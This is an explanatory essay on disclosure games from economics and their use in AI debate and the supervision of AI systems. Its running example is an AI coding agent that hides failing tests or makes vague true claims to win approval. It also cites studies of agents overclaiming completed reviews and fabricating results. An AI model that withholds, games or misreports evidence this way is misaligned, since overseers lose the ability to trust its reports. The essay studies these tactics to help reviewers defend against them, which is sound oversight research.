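# When selectively revealed evidence lets a weak judge reach the truth: disclosure games and AI debate

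## Advocates, evidence and a judge: how the game is set up

A disclosure game is a model from economics of decisions that rest on someone else's evidence. One or more advocates hold evidence that they can show or withhold but cannot fake. Each wants a particular decision whatever the truth is, and a judge decides based on what they choose to show. Economists usually call the advocate a sender and the judge a receiver. The first such models, from around 1980, dealt with sellers who know more than their buyers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) surveys them under the name "persuasion games". A similar structure appears in AI safety, where researchers want people or weaker AI systems to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

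Suppose an AI coding agent has written a payment module and is trying to get a human reviewer to approve it. The agent ran ten stress tests on a server that signs every result, so the agent cannot alter a failure or invent a pass. The reviewer sees only the results the agent forwards. Six tests passed and four failed, and the agent forwards only the six passes.

Suppose a sound module passes each test 80 percent of the time and a faulty one 40 percent, with independent results, and the reviewer starts at even odds. Each pass then doubles the odds that the module is sound, and each failure divides them by three. The six passes alone give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent. Adding the four failures brings the odds to 64 to 81, or about 44 percent. A reviewer who treats the six passes as the whole record is therefore badly wrong, even though the agent has not lied.

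The example is invented, but real AI agents have shown the same behavior. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either didn't mention the gap or claimed a complete review that its own records contradicted. Only the omission counts as withholding in a disclosure game, because the false claim is a lie and the game doesn't allow lies. So the theory applies to an AI agent only where something outside the agent, such as the signing server, makes the evidence hard to fake. That condition matters in practice, because agents may do more than report selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites case studies of AI research agents that point to selective reporting, and also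 a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 percent of the cases inspected.

### The game, step by step

1. Chance settles the state of the world, here whether the module is sound or faulty. Everyone starts from the same prior, the probability they give each state before any evidence arrives.
2. Each advocate receives its evidence. It may learn the state exactly, get a noisy indication of it, or get nothing at all.
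3. Each advocate sends the judge a message, which may be silence.
4. The judge forms a belief about the state and makes a decision.
5. Everyone receives a payoff. The judge's depends on the decision and the state, the advocate's on the decision alone (or on the judge's belief, where the decision follows the belief closely).

The rule for messages in step 3 makes this a disclosure game because the advocate may withhold information but may not lie. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) treat a message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. An agent with six passes out of ten may prove "exactly six", "at least four", or "somewhere between zero and ten", which is equivalent to silence. It may not say "at least seven", which excludes the true number.

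In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) give advocates fewer options. An advocate can show its evidence or say nothing, and one without evidence can only say nothing, so it cannot prove that it has none. They note that allowing more true statements would not change their results, because advocates gain nothing from being vague when the judge reads vague statements skeptically. Each advocate in their model draws its own evidence, independently of the others once the state is fixed, whereas most earlier models with several advocates give all of them the same information. Each advocate also has a fixed bias, which is +1 if it wants to raise the judge's belief and −1 if it wants to lower it. Two advocates are opposed if their biases have different signs.

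The usual reason for assuming that nobody fakes evidence is that liars face heavy penalties if the judge catches them. Medicine offers a rough parallel. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, note that falsifying trial data is less common than hiding or delaying results, and that it typically draws harsher punishment. Delay is routine. Of 4,209 trials that owed results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, only 40.9 percent met the one-year deadline.

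The judge forms its belief by Bayes' rule, which weighs each state by how likely it was to produce what the judge has seen:

P(sound | message) = P(message | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(message | sound) × P(sound) + P(message | faulty) × P(faulty)]

The formula uses the message rather than the test result, and most of the theory follows from that difference. If the example had only one test, and the agent always showed a pass and hid a failure, a sound module would lead to silence 20 percent of the time and a faulty one 60 percent. The reviewer's silence belief (what the judge believes after an advocate discloses nothing) should then be a 25 percent chance that the module is sound. If the agent never forwarded anything, silence would carry no information and the belief would stay at 50 percent. The judge therefore cannot interpret a message, or the lack of one, without some view of how the advocate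 chooses what to send.

But the advocate's best message depends on how the judge will interpret it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, together with the judge's beliefs, at which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy. Titova and Zhang's definition has four conditions. In every state, the advocate sends the permitted message that serves it best. The judge makes the best decision given its belief. That belief follows Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies, and it never gives weight to a state that the message has ruled out. Bayes' rule does not apply when the judge receives a message that no advocate was expected to send, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The judge may then believe anything the message has not disproved. Skeptical inference means reading whatever an advocate leaves unsaid in the way least favorable to that advocate, and it often enters the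 theory as the belief assumed in these cases.

### What counts as success

The standard for any judge is the full-information decision, which is the decision the judge would make after seeing all the evidence the advocates hold. Suppose that approving a faulty module does four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The reviewer should then approve only if the module is at least 80 percent likely to be sound. Seven passes and three failures put that probability at about 83 percent, which is enough to approve, while six passes and four failures put it at 44 percent. The full-information decision in the opening case is therefore to reject, and an agent that wins approval by showing only its six passes has led the reviewer to the wrong decision.

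This standard applies only to the reviewer's decision. If the agent proves only that at least seven tests passed, the reviewer never learns the exact number, but the decision is just as good without it.

The standard also does not require the decision to be right. Suppose the module has a fault that none of the ten tests exercises. Its test results are the same as a sound module's, so the agent has the same evidence and sends the same messages in both cases, and any rule the reviewer follows must treat the two cases alike. Adding advocates helps only if one of them knows something the agent does not.

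### Two neighboring games: cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion

Without the signing server, the agent could simply write "all ten tests passed". This is cheap talk, a claim that the agent can make freely and the judge cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the original model, in which an informed party reports to a decision maker whose interests differ somewhat from its own. In equilibrium, the reports are coarse. The informed party divides the range of possible observations into intervals and in effect reports only which interval its observation falls in.

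Even that much requires some common interest. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) explains why, using an advocate who wants the same thing in every state. If some message made a rational judge more favorable, the advocate would send it whatever the truth was. But a message sent in every state carries no information, so it could not make the judge more favorable. An agent that always wants approval therefore cannot persuade a rational judge with bare assurances. Kartik and colleagues find that adding cheap talk to verifiable evidence makes no difference in their model either.

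Bayesian persuasion changes a different assumption by having the advocate commit to an information policy before it learns anything. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation and must report its full outcome. The best design for the prosecutor always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 percent of defendants (the 30 percent who are guilty plus three sevenths of the 70 percent who are innocent), and half of those it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor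 designed the investigation to get convictions.

The coding agent could do the same by choosing its test suite in advance and letting the server publish everything. With the reviewer's 80 percent bar and even prior odds, the agent's ideal suite would pass every sound module and a quarter of the faulty ones, and the agent would win approval 62.5 percent of the time instead of 50. The reviewer would see all the evidence and so by definition make the full-information decision, but the agent would have chosen how informative that evidence would be.

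*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, 2019) fits all three games into one model with two settings: whether the advocate can lie, and how likely it is to be held to the policy it announced. Binding an advocate who can lie makes it convey more, because the judge then has reason to believe what it says, but binding one who can only withhold makes it convey less, because it escapes the pressure to reveal its evidence that the unraveling argument describes. A judge may also be able to bind itself, by fixing its decision rule before any evidence arrives and keeping to it. This is called the judge's commitment, and it is a separate assumption that is not part of the basic disclosure game.

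### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Each system tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one system's gain is the other's loss. The verdict is the training reward. After training, a user can stop at the opening answers and skip the debate.

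Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know any of this beforehand, as long as each debater has a reason to bring up what the other left out. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others, though they also prove results about idealized versions of the game.

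Debate shares features with a disclosure game but isn't one. Most of what debaters say is argument or assertion, and much of it is cheap talk until the judge can check it. When the material is too large to show whole, such as a huge image or a long document, the debaters reveal small pieces of it as verifiable evidence. *AI safety via debate* states that debate works only if these pieces cannot be lies. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The debaters are also free to give the same answer, although researchers usually assign them opposite sides in experiments. In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it, which is much closer to the lone agent and its reviewer.

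The judge's role also differs. In a disclosure game, the judge is a player who anticipates the advocates' strategies and chooses the best response. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, instead treat the judge of a debate as a fixed part of the game, like the rules. This seems more realistic for a real person or a given language model, since either may be less suspicious than a theorem requires.

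### Four ways a judge can be weak

A judge may be weaker than the debaters because it lacks evidence they have. Researchers create this gap deliberately in information-asymmetric debate. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, both debaters read a source text and argue for opposing answers, while the judge sees only the transcript. Irving and colleagues had suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" as a stand-in, because systems that outclassed humans were scarce in 2018. Researchers can now also use a gap in ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave debaters no private documents and had a stronger model argue before non-experts and weaker models. Disclosure theory is more informative about the gap in evidence than about the gap in ability.

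A judge who sees everything may still be unable to check a long argument. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument whose flaw even an honest opponent cannot point to. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol to deal with it for one class of questions. Extra rounds of debate can partly make up for a judge's weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) weakened an AI judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. When they added a rebuttal after the critic's turn, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

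A judge who checks every item perfectly can still make a separate mistake, which is failing to correct for selection. The reviewer who verifies six signatures and concludes that the module is 98 percent likely to be sound has read each test correctly but has not allowed for the advocate choosing which tests to show. Dai and colleagues call the resulting opinion a "naive belief", meaning what the judge would think if the items shown were everything the advocate found. A judge who decides this way is called an averaging judge.

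Finally, the judge may not know what the advocates want, and so may not know what to suspect when evidence is missing. If the agent wants approval, the reviewer should suspect that the four missing results are failures, but if the agent is secretly trying to get the module rejected, the reviewer should suspect that they are passes. Most disclosure models avoid this problem by assuming that every advocate's bias is common knowledge. *Strategic Argumentation*, a model of experts who give reasons for and against a choice, is one of the exceptions because its decision maker does not know which way the expert leans.

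## Why an informed advocate ends up revealing everything

A judge does best against a single advocate who certainly has the evidence and whose aim is known. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that such an advocate gains nothing by withholding evidence, even if it has no opponent to expose it and no law requires it to speak. Economists call the reasoning unraveling, because any plan to withhold fails step by step, starting with the best evidence.

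### Four grades

Suppose the server gives the payment module a single signed grade from 1 to 4, each equally likely. The coding agent knows the grade, and the reviewer knows that it does. The agent either forwards the grade or says nothing. The reviewer then sets the size of the rollout in proportion to the grade they expect, and the agent wants the largest possible rollout.

Suppose the reviewer at first expects the agent to stay silent whatever the grade is. Silence then carries no information, so the reviewer treats it as the average grade, 2.5. An agent with a 3 or a 4 does better by showing its grade. Once those grades are shown, silence can only mean a 1 or a 2, so the reviewer treats it as 1.5. An agent with a 2 now does better by showing its grade too, so silence means grade 1. An agent with a 1 gets the same rollout whether it shows its grade or stays silent, and the reviewer knows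 the grade in all four cases.

These rounds are steps in an argument and don't take place in time, so the reviewer needs no history with the agent. Grossman stresses the same point about buyers and sellers. The reviewer only needs to ask which agents would benefit from staying silent.

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. If the agent stays silent about some set of grades, silence earns the average of that set. When the set contains more than one grade, the best is above the average, so an agent holding it would reveal it. Only one grade can therefore stay hidden, and it must be the lowest, because otherwise an agent with a 1 would stay silent to pass for something better.

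Grossman wanted to know whether a consumer law that forces sellers to disclose adds anything to a rule against lying. When many sellers compete, the good ones have an obvious reason to disclose, because it sets them apart. He showed that a monopolist facing rational buyers discloses just as much.

### Vague statements and the general proof

An agent that can also prove vaguer things, such as "the grade is at least 2", still ends up revealing everything. In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that could hold anything from zero to 100. The seller can't put a false label on the box, but may leave it blank or give only a lower bound. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a blank label means the box is empty. If a seller proves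 only that the quality is the third, sixth or seventh on a list ordered from worst to best, the buyer should conclude that it is the third.

In each case the buyer uses skeptical inference, which means assuming the worst state consistent with the message. The general proof has two parts. Let g(x) be the quality the judge would estimate after seeing all the evidence x, and suppose the advocate always gains when that estimate rises.

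The first part shows that full disclosure is an equilibrium. A skeptical judge responds to any message by estimating the lowest g among the states the message allows. Since the message must be true, the actual evidence x is one of those states, so the judge's estimate can't be higher than g(x). The advocate gets exactly g(x) by showing x itself, so no other message does better, and the judge's estimate is correct.

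The second part, which is Milgrom's, shows that no equilibrium has a different result. In any equilibrium, let e(x) be the judge's estimate after the advocate's message when the evidence is x. The advocate could always have shown x, so e(x) ≥ g(x) for every x. But a judge who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so e(x) and g(x) both average to the judge's original estimate. Since e is never below g and has the same average, the two must be equal, except on evidence with zero probability. The judge could overrate the advocate on some evidence only by underrating it on other evidence, and an underrated advocate would show what it has. With the four grades, the estimates must be at least 1, 2, 3 and 4 and must average 2.5, so they are exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4.

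Full disclosure in Milgrom's sense requires only that the message hide nothing that would change the decision, so the advocate can leave some items out. In the earlier example, the agent ran ten tests and forwarded six passes. A reviewer who knows that the agent ran ten should assume the other four failed and reject the module, which is the same decision the reviewer would make after seeing all ten results.

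Skeptical inference also requires fairly little knowledge from a weak judge, who has to know which states are possible and how they rank, but not how likely they are. As long as the advocate holds the evidence and can't fake it, a judge who always assumes the worst never overrates the true state, even if the advocate behaves in ways the theory doesn't predict.

The proof assumes that the judge listens. Milgrom points out an "unnatural" equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and always orders the same quantity, so the salesman has no reason to say anything useful. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in their own interest after any report, including a precise one they didn't expect.

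### What the argument takes for granted

The result depends on five premises. Changing any one of them in the example with four grades lets some grades stay hidden.

1. The judge knows that the advocate holds the evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that the server never delivered the grade, and the agent can't prove that it has nothing. Silence may then be innocent. It ends up worth about 2.17, so grades 1 and 2 hide behind it and only 3 and 4 come out. Milgrom's model avoids this by letting the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

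2. Showing evidence is free. If forwarding the grade costs the agent the equivalent of 1.2 grades, an agent with a 2 nets 0.8 by showing it. Silence brings at least 1 even on the harshest reading, so the 2 stays hidden. Grossman also has in mind the cost of making evidence understood. A doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might have to give the patient four years' worth of medical training.

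3. The advocate can prove every fact. If the server certifies only whether the grade is at least 3, an agent with a 4 can't separate itself from one with a 3, and the reviewer has to treat both as 3.5. A judge with limited attention creates a similar problem. Suppose the module has two independent grades and the reviewer has time to read one. The agent shows the higher grade. If that is a 4, the reviewer expects the other to be about 2.3, and a module with a 4 and a 1 gets the same rollout as a module with two 4s. Milgrom proves a general version in which the buyer can absorb only a fixed number of items. In one equilibrium the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported.

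4. The advocate always wants to move the decision the same way. Suppose instead that the agent wants a rollout suited to a grade of 3, perhaps because a larger one would attract scrutiny. It shows a 3 if it has one, but it may keep quiet about a 1, a 2 or a 4. Silence is then worth about 2.33, which is closer to 3 than the agent would get by showing a 2 or a 4.

5. The judge knows which way the advocate leans and draws the skeptical inference. A reviewer who always values silence at 2.5 never learns of grades 1 and 2 and overrates them both. Knowing the direction matters just as much. Suppose the agent is equally likely to want a large rollout or a small one. An agent that wants a large one hides grades 1 and 2, and an agent that wants a small one hides 3 and 4. Silence stays at 2.5, and half of all grades never come out.

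Grossman suggests a partial way around the third premise. A seller who can't prove quality before the sale may be able to promise compensation if the product breaks. Buyers can then apply the same suspicion to warranties, treating anything short of a full one as a sign of low quality. This works only if both sides can observe the breakdown.

### Which wishes still allow full disclosure

The premise about the advocate's wishes is stronger than the proof needs. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) considers informed players who can make certifiable statements to each other before they play a game. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) restates the conditions for full disclosure in that setting. The states must have an order in which a player always gains from being thought to be in a higher state, and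 in every state the player must be able to prove that the truth is at least that high. An agent with a 3 therefore needs to prove only "at least 3", not "exactly 3", and a certificate for "at most 3" would be useless to it.

A standard example is a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce and only the firm knows its own costs. If a rival thinks a firm's costs are high, it expects the firm to produce little, so it produces more, and the firm's profit falls. Every firm therefore wants its rivals to think its costs are low. If a firm doesn't disclose its costs, rivals can assume they are the highest possible, so even inefficient firms end up disclosing theirs.

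Hagenbach and colleagues drop the assumption that the advocate always wants to push the judge's belief in the same direction. In their model, an advocate "wants to masquerade" as another state if it would do better by being taken for that state than by revealing the true one. Each such wish can be drawn as an arrow from the true state to the state the advocate would like to fake. A worst-case type for a message is a state that the message allows and that no arrow reaches from any other state the message allows. If the judge attributes an unexpected message to its worst-case type, no advocate gains by sending it instead of revealing the true state. This defines skeptical inference without ranking the states from bad to good.

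With this definition, they prove that full disclosure is an equilibrium if two conditions hold. Every message the advocate could send must have a worst-case type, and for each state the advocate must have a separate message, available in that state, for which that state is a worst-case type. The two conditions are also necessary if the judge always attributes an unexpected message to one particular state. The first condition holds whenever the arrows never form a loop.

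This covers every advocate who wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Such an advocate ranks the judge's possible beliefs in the same order in every state, so the arrows always point from a less preferred belief to a more preferred one and can't form a loop. One example is the agent that wants a rollout suited to grade 3. When the grade is 1, it wants to pass for any other grade, and when the grade is 2 or 4, it wants to pass for a 3. It never wants to pass for a 1, so if the reviewer reads silence as a 1, the reviewer always learns the grade.

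But the same agent could also keep three grades hidden, as premise 4 showed. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists, while Milgrom proves that every equilibrium has full disclosure. The difference matters because the judge may not get to choose which equilibrium is played. Mathis's *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* gives conditions for both kinds of result when the advocate can prove only some facts.

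Loops appear when what the advocate wants depends on the truth. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes a case with two possible decisions, where the advocate always prefers the one an informed judge would not take. If the judge responds to silence with one decision, the advocate stays silent in the states that call for the other. If the judge responds by choosing at random, the advocate gains from silence in every state. So full disclosure isn't an equilibrium here, however suspicious the judge is.

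A hidden bias can have the same effect. In an example from Hagenbach and colleagues, a judge chooses between policies A and B or keeps the status quo. The expert has evidence for one of the policies and also favors one of them, but the judge doesn't know which one the expert favors. An expert who says nothing may favor A and have evidence for B, or favor B and have evidence for A. Full disclosure is possible only if the judge is willing to keep the status quo when the expert stays silent, and the expert dislikes that even more than losing to the other policy. Otherwise, at best, the judge hears only from experts whose evidence matches their bias, which is half of them in the example.

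### When revealing the truth never pays

Milgrom's proof works because, if an advocate sent the same message in several states, they would strictly gain in at least one of them by revealing the true state instead. Ali and colleagues study situations in which the advocate never gains by doing this. Their main example is a buyer who can prove how much they value a product before a monopolist sets its price.

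Suppose the buyer's value is $20, $30, $40 or $50, each equally likely. If the buyer says nothing, the seller does best by charging $30, which brings in $22.50 on average. Charging $20 or $40 would bring in an average of $20. At a price of $30, a buyer with a value of $40 or $50 keeps $10 or $20. If the buyer proved the value, the seller would charge that amount and the buyer would keep nothing. So complete silence is an equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if the seller takes silence to mean a value of $50 and charges $50, the buyer gains nothing by staying silent.

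Their general theorem has three assumptions: the advocate never strictly gains by fully revealing the truth, every message has a worst-case type, and the judge's best responses are suitably continuous. The theorem compares the disclosure game with Bayesian persuasion. Any pair of payoffs that the two sides could get under some information policy fixed in advance is also available, to as close an approximation as one likes, in an equilibrium of the disclosure game. The possible outcomes therefore run from full disclosure through many kinds of partial disclosure to complete silence. (The states may be finite in number, but then none of them can be too likely.)

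In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that people who were free to disclose their results would in effect be forced to. In an application to insurance, Ali and colleagues find that the freedom to disclose can help or hurt buyers, depending on which equilibrium arises. In some equilibria buyers do almost as well as possible, and in others they do worse than if disclosure were impossible.

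A strict advocate, who wants a particular decision whatever the truth is, usually gains by proving good news. Ali and colleagues confirm that the classic result holds again in that case, if the judge can match the decision closely to the evidence. The main worry for AI oversight is that the judge may be unable to do this.

### When the judge can only approve or reject

Titova and Zhang keep the assumption that the advocate always wants to move the judge in the same direction, but they limit the judge to a finite number of decisions. A belief more favorable to the advocate then doesn't always lead to a more favorable decision, so the advocate with the best evidence may have no reason to distinguish itself from advocates with weaker evidence.

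The ten tests show how much this can matter. If the reviewer sees every result, a module needs seven passes to clear the 80 percent bar. Now suppose that an agent with six or more passes always proves only that at least six tests passed. A sound module passes at least six tests about 97 percent of the time and a faulty one about 17 percent, so the reviewer puts the probability that the module is sound at 85 percent and approves it. An agent with nine passes could prove all nine, but its module is already approved. An agent with five passes can't prove that at least six tests passed. Neither the agent nor the reviewer has a reason to change strategy, so modules with exactly six passes, which make up about a tenth of all modules, are always approved even though they are only 44 percent likely to be sound.

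The reviewer in this equilibrium is fully rational and knows the agent's strategy. The reviewer would be wrong to read "at least six" as "exactly six", because agents with seven to ten passes send the same message.

Titova and Zhang identify two requirements for such an outcome. In every state, the advocate must do at least as well as it would by proving that state, and each decision must be the best one for the judge given all the states that lead to it. Every equilibrium meets both requirements, and any plan that assigns one decision to each state and meets both is an equilibrium. Their proof uses skeptical inference only to punish messages that the judge didn't expect, so the skepticism helps keep the concealment in place.

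Irrelevant detail can help the advocate win approval in more cases. The agent in the example could go further and prove that "either at least six tests passed, or exactly five did, including tests 1 and 2". The module is still 82 percent likely to be sound given that proof, so the reviewer approves it, and some modules with five passes now get through as well. Which tests passed has no bearing on soundness in this example, but mentioning them lets the agent include only some of the five-pass modules, few enough that the reviewer still approves.

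When the judge has two decisions and the states form a continuum, Titova and Zhang show that the advocate can always do as well as it could by committing to an information policy in advance. The same holds approximately for a finite number of states if each is unlikely enough. The result fails in the prosecutor example from Bayesian persuasion, which has only two states. A prosecutor who already knows that the defendant is innocent would always send whatever message leads to a conviction. The judge would anticipate this and convict only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants, instead of the 60 percent convicted when the prosecutor can commit.

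Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work out a case in which a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or a bundle of the product and an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants the product if expected quality is at least 1/2, and the bundle if it is at least 3/4. Suppose the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, the buyer purchases the bundle when quality is above 11/16 and also when it is between 1/4 and 5/16. Products with quality between 5/16 and 11/16 sell without the add-on. Some poor products therefore sell with the add-on while much better ones don't, because the seller groups the poor products with the best ones until the group's average quality is exactly 3/4.

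The buyer's desire for good products limits this. If the product alone earns 60 percent as much as the bundle, the seller's ideal plan would put some goods with quality above 3/4 into the middle group. But a seller with one of those goods could sell the bundle by proving its quality, so the plan fails and the seller has to accept earning less.

Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure is still an equilibrium in these games, and the best one for the judge. But the same game also has an equilibrium that is best for the seller, and others that give the seller every payoff in between. They conclude that a rule requiring disclosure may help here, which qualifies Grossman's more reassuring conclusion about monopolists. Another remedy is to let the decision vary by degree. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can purchase any fraction of a unit and the seller reveals everything. If the buyer can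 purchase only whole units, the seller may withhold evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who scaled the rollout to the probability that the module is sound would give an agent with seven passes a reason to distinguish itself from one with six. The judge of an AI debate usually picks one of two answers, which gives the debaters no such reason.

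## When an advocate may have nothing to show

Unraveling fails if the judge isn't sure that the advocate has any evidence, because a silent advocate may have nothing to show. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers hold back information, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. That work led to a model that Jung and Kwon (1988) developed further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Economists now usually use this model to explain partial disclosure.

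### The disclosure threshold

Suppose the server gives the payment module a grade anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, but delivers it to the coding agent only with probability p. An agent that received no grade can't prove that it received none. Everything else is as in the example with four grades.

If every agent with a grade showed it, only agents without one would be silent, so the reviewer would value silence at 1/2, the average grade. An agent with a 0.3 would then do better by hiding it. But once agents hide low grades, the reviewer values silence at less than 1/2, and an agent with a grade just below 1/2 does better by showing it. In equilibrium, the agent shows only grades above a disclosure threshold t, which equals the value the reviewer gives silence.

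A silent agent may have no grade, which happens with probability 1 − p and leaves an expected grade of 1/2. Or it may be hiding a grade below t, which happens with probability pt and means an average grade of t/2. The silence belief is the weighted average of the two:

silence belief = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

An agent whose grade is exactly t must be indifferent between showing it and hiding it, so silence must be worth t. Setting the silence belief equal to t gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

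t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

The threshold is 0.41 when p is 0.5, 0.24 when p is 0.9, and 0.09 when p is 0.99. Disclosure therefore approaches completeness slowly as the reviewer becomes surer that the agent has a grade. The threshold doesn't fall to 0.01 until p is about 0.9999. In this example the agent stays silent with probability √(1 − p). When p is 0.99, one agent in ten is silent, but only one in a hundred has no grade, so nine out of ten silent agents are hiding a grade.

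The same reasoning works for other distributions. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves that there is exactly one threshold whenever the evidence varies continuously over a bounded range, and that this threshold is below the average. It is below the average because silent advocates include both those who have nothing, who are average, and those who are hiding something worse than average. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, the chance of disclosure doesn't depend on its mean or variance, so agents that the reviewer already knows do good work are no more likely to disclose than others.

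Kartik and colleagues' main model adds a second advocate and message costs, but they also prove that with a lone advocate, the silence belief is lowest exactly at the equilibrium threshold. If the threshold were lower, the agent would be showing some grades worth less than silence, and hiding them would lower the average. If it were higher, the agent would be hiding some grades worth more than silence, which would raise the average. Smith notes that no disclosure policy could produce a lower silence belief than the equilibrium one. With p at 0.5, a reviewer who values silence at 0.41 therefore never overrates silent agents on average, whatever rule the agents use to decide what to hide. The reviewer needs to know p and the range of grades, but not the agents' strategy.

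### What suspicion costs an advocate with no evidence

Agents that have no grade lose from this. With p at 0.5, the reviewer values them at 0.41 instead of 0.5. Agents that hide their grades are also valued at 0.41, though their average grade is 0.21. The first group's total loss equals the second group's total gain, because a rational reviewer is right on average.

A maximally skeptical reviewer, who reads silence as a grade of 0, treats the first group much worse. Every agent with a grade then shows it, as in the unraveling argument, so the only silent agents are those with nothing to show. The reviewer values them at 0, when the full-information estimate is 1/2. Such a reviewer still never overrates anyone, but one who noticed this error would go back to valuing silence at 1/2.

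With p at 0.5, the average squared error against the full-information estimate is 0.125 for the maximally skeptical reviewer and about 0.016 for the reviewer in equilibrium. Even with p at 0.99, the skeptical reviewer does somewhat worse, at 0.0025 against 0.0019. The skeptical reviewer judges every agent with a grade correctly, but the errors about agents without one are large enough to outweigh this.

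Outside news can lead an agent to disclose evidence it had been hiding. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn of bad news independently, managers may disclose that things are not as bad as investors fear, revealing that they had withheld information. Suppose p is 0.5 and an agent is hiding a grade of 0.3. If the reviewer unexpectedly learns that the grade is no higher than 0.5, the threshold falls by half, to 0.21, so the agent now gains by showing its 0.3.

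How well the model fits depends on whether the advocate could plausibly have nothing to show. Smith considers it a good match for drug and biotech firms, whose trial results arrive at times outsiders don't know, and a poor match for earnings forecasts, because managers always know something about their firm's earnings. Managers disclose bad news more often than the models predict. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. An advocate that cares only about the current decision has neither motive.

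### Many items: good news out, bad news hidden

An advocate with several pieces of evidence can show some and hide others, so the judge has to be suspicious of what it shows as well as of its silence. *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin 2003) and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin 2006) study a firm with several independent projects. Each project succeeds with probability r, and by the time of the report the manager has learned each outcome with probability θ. The manager chooses which known outcomes to show.

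Full disclosure is never an equilibrium here. If investors believed that the manager was reporting everything, they would treat each missing project as unfinished and give it the average chance of success. The manager would then gain by leaving out the failures. Shin's main equilibrium is the "sanitization strategy", in which the manager shows every success and no failures. Investors expect this and mark down every project they haven't heard about. A missing project is either a success that the manager hasn't learned of, with probability r(1 − θ), or a failure, with probability 1 − r. The chance that it is a success is therefore

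q = (r − θr) ÷ (1 − θr)

Suppose the coding agent has written fixes for ten bugs. Each fix works with probability 0.5, and the agent has had time to test each one with probability 0.8. It forwards three successes. A reviewer who assumes that the other seven are untested expects 3.5 of them to work, which makes 6.5 in total. A maximally skeptical reviewer assumes that all seven fail and expects a total of 3. The formula gives each missing fix a one in six chance of working, so the correct expected total is about 4.2.

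The judge should also be less certain after a weak report. If the agent forwards eight successes, only two fixes remain in doubt, compared with seven in the first case. Shin therefore predicts that returns in financial markets should vary more after a poor disclosure than after a good one. He also warns that the game has other, more complicated equilibria, and treats the sanitization strategy as a caricature of how managers use their discretion.

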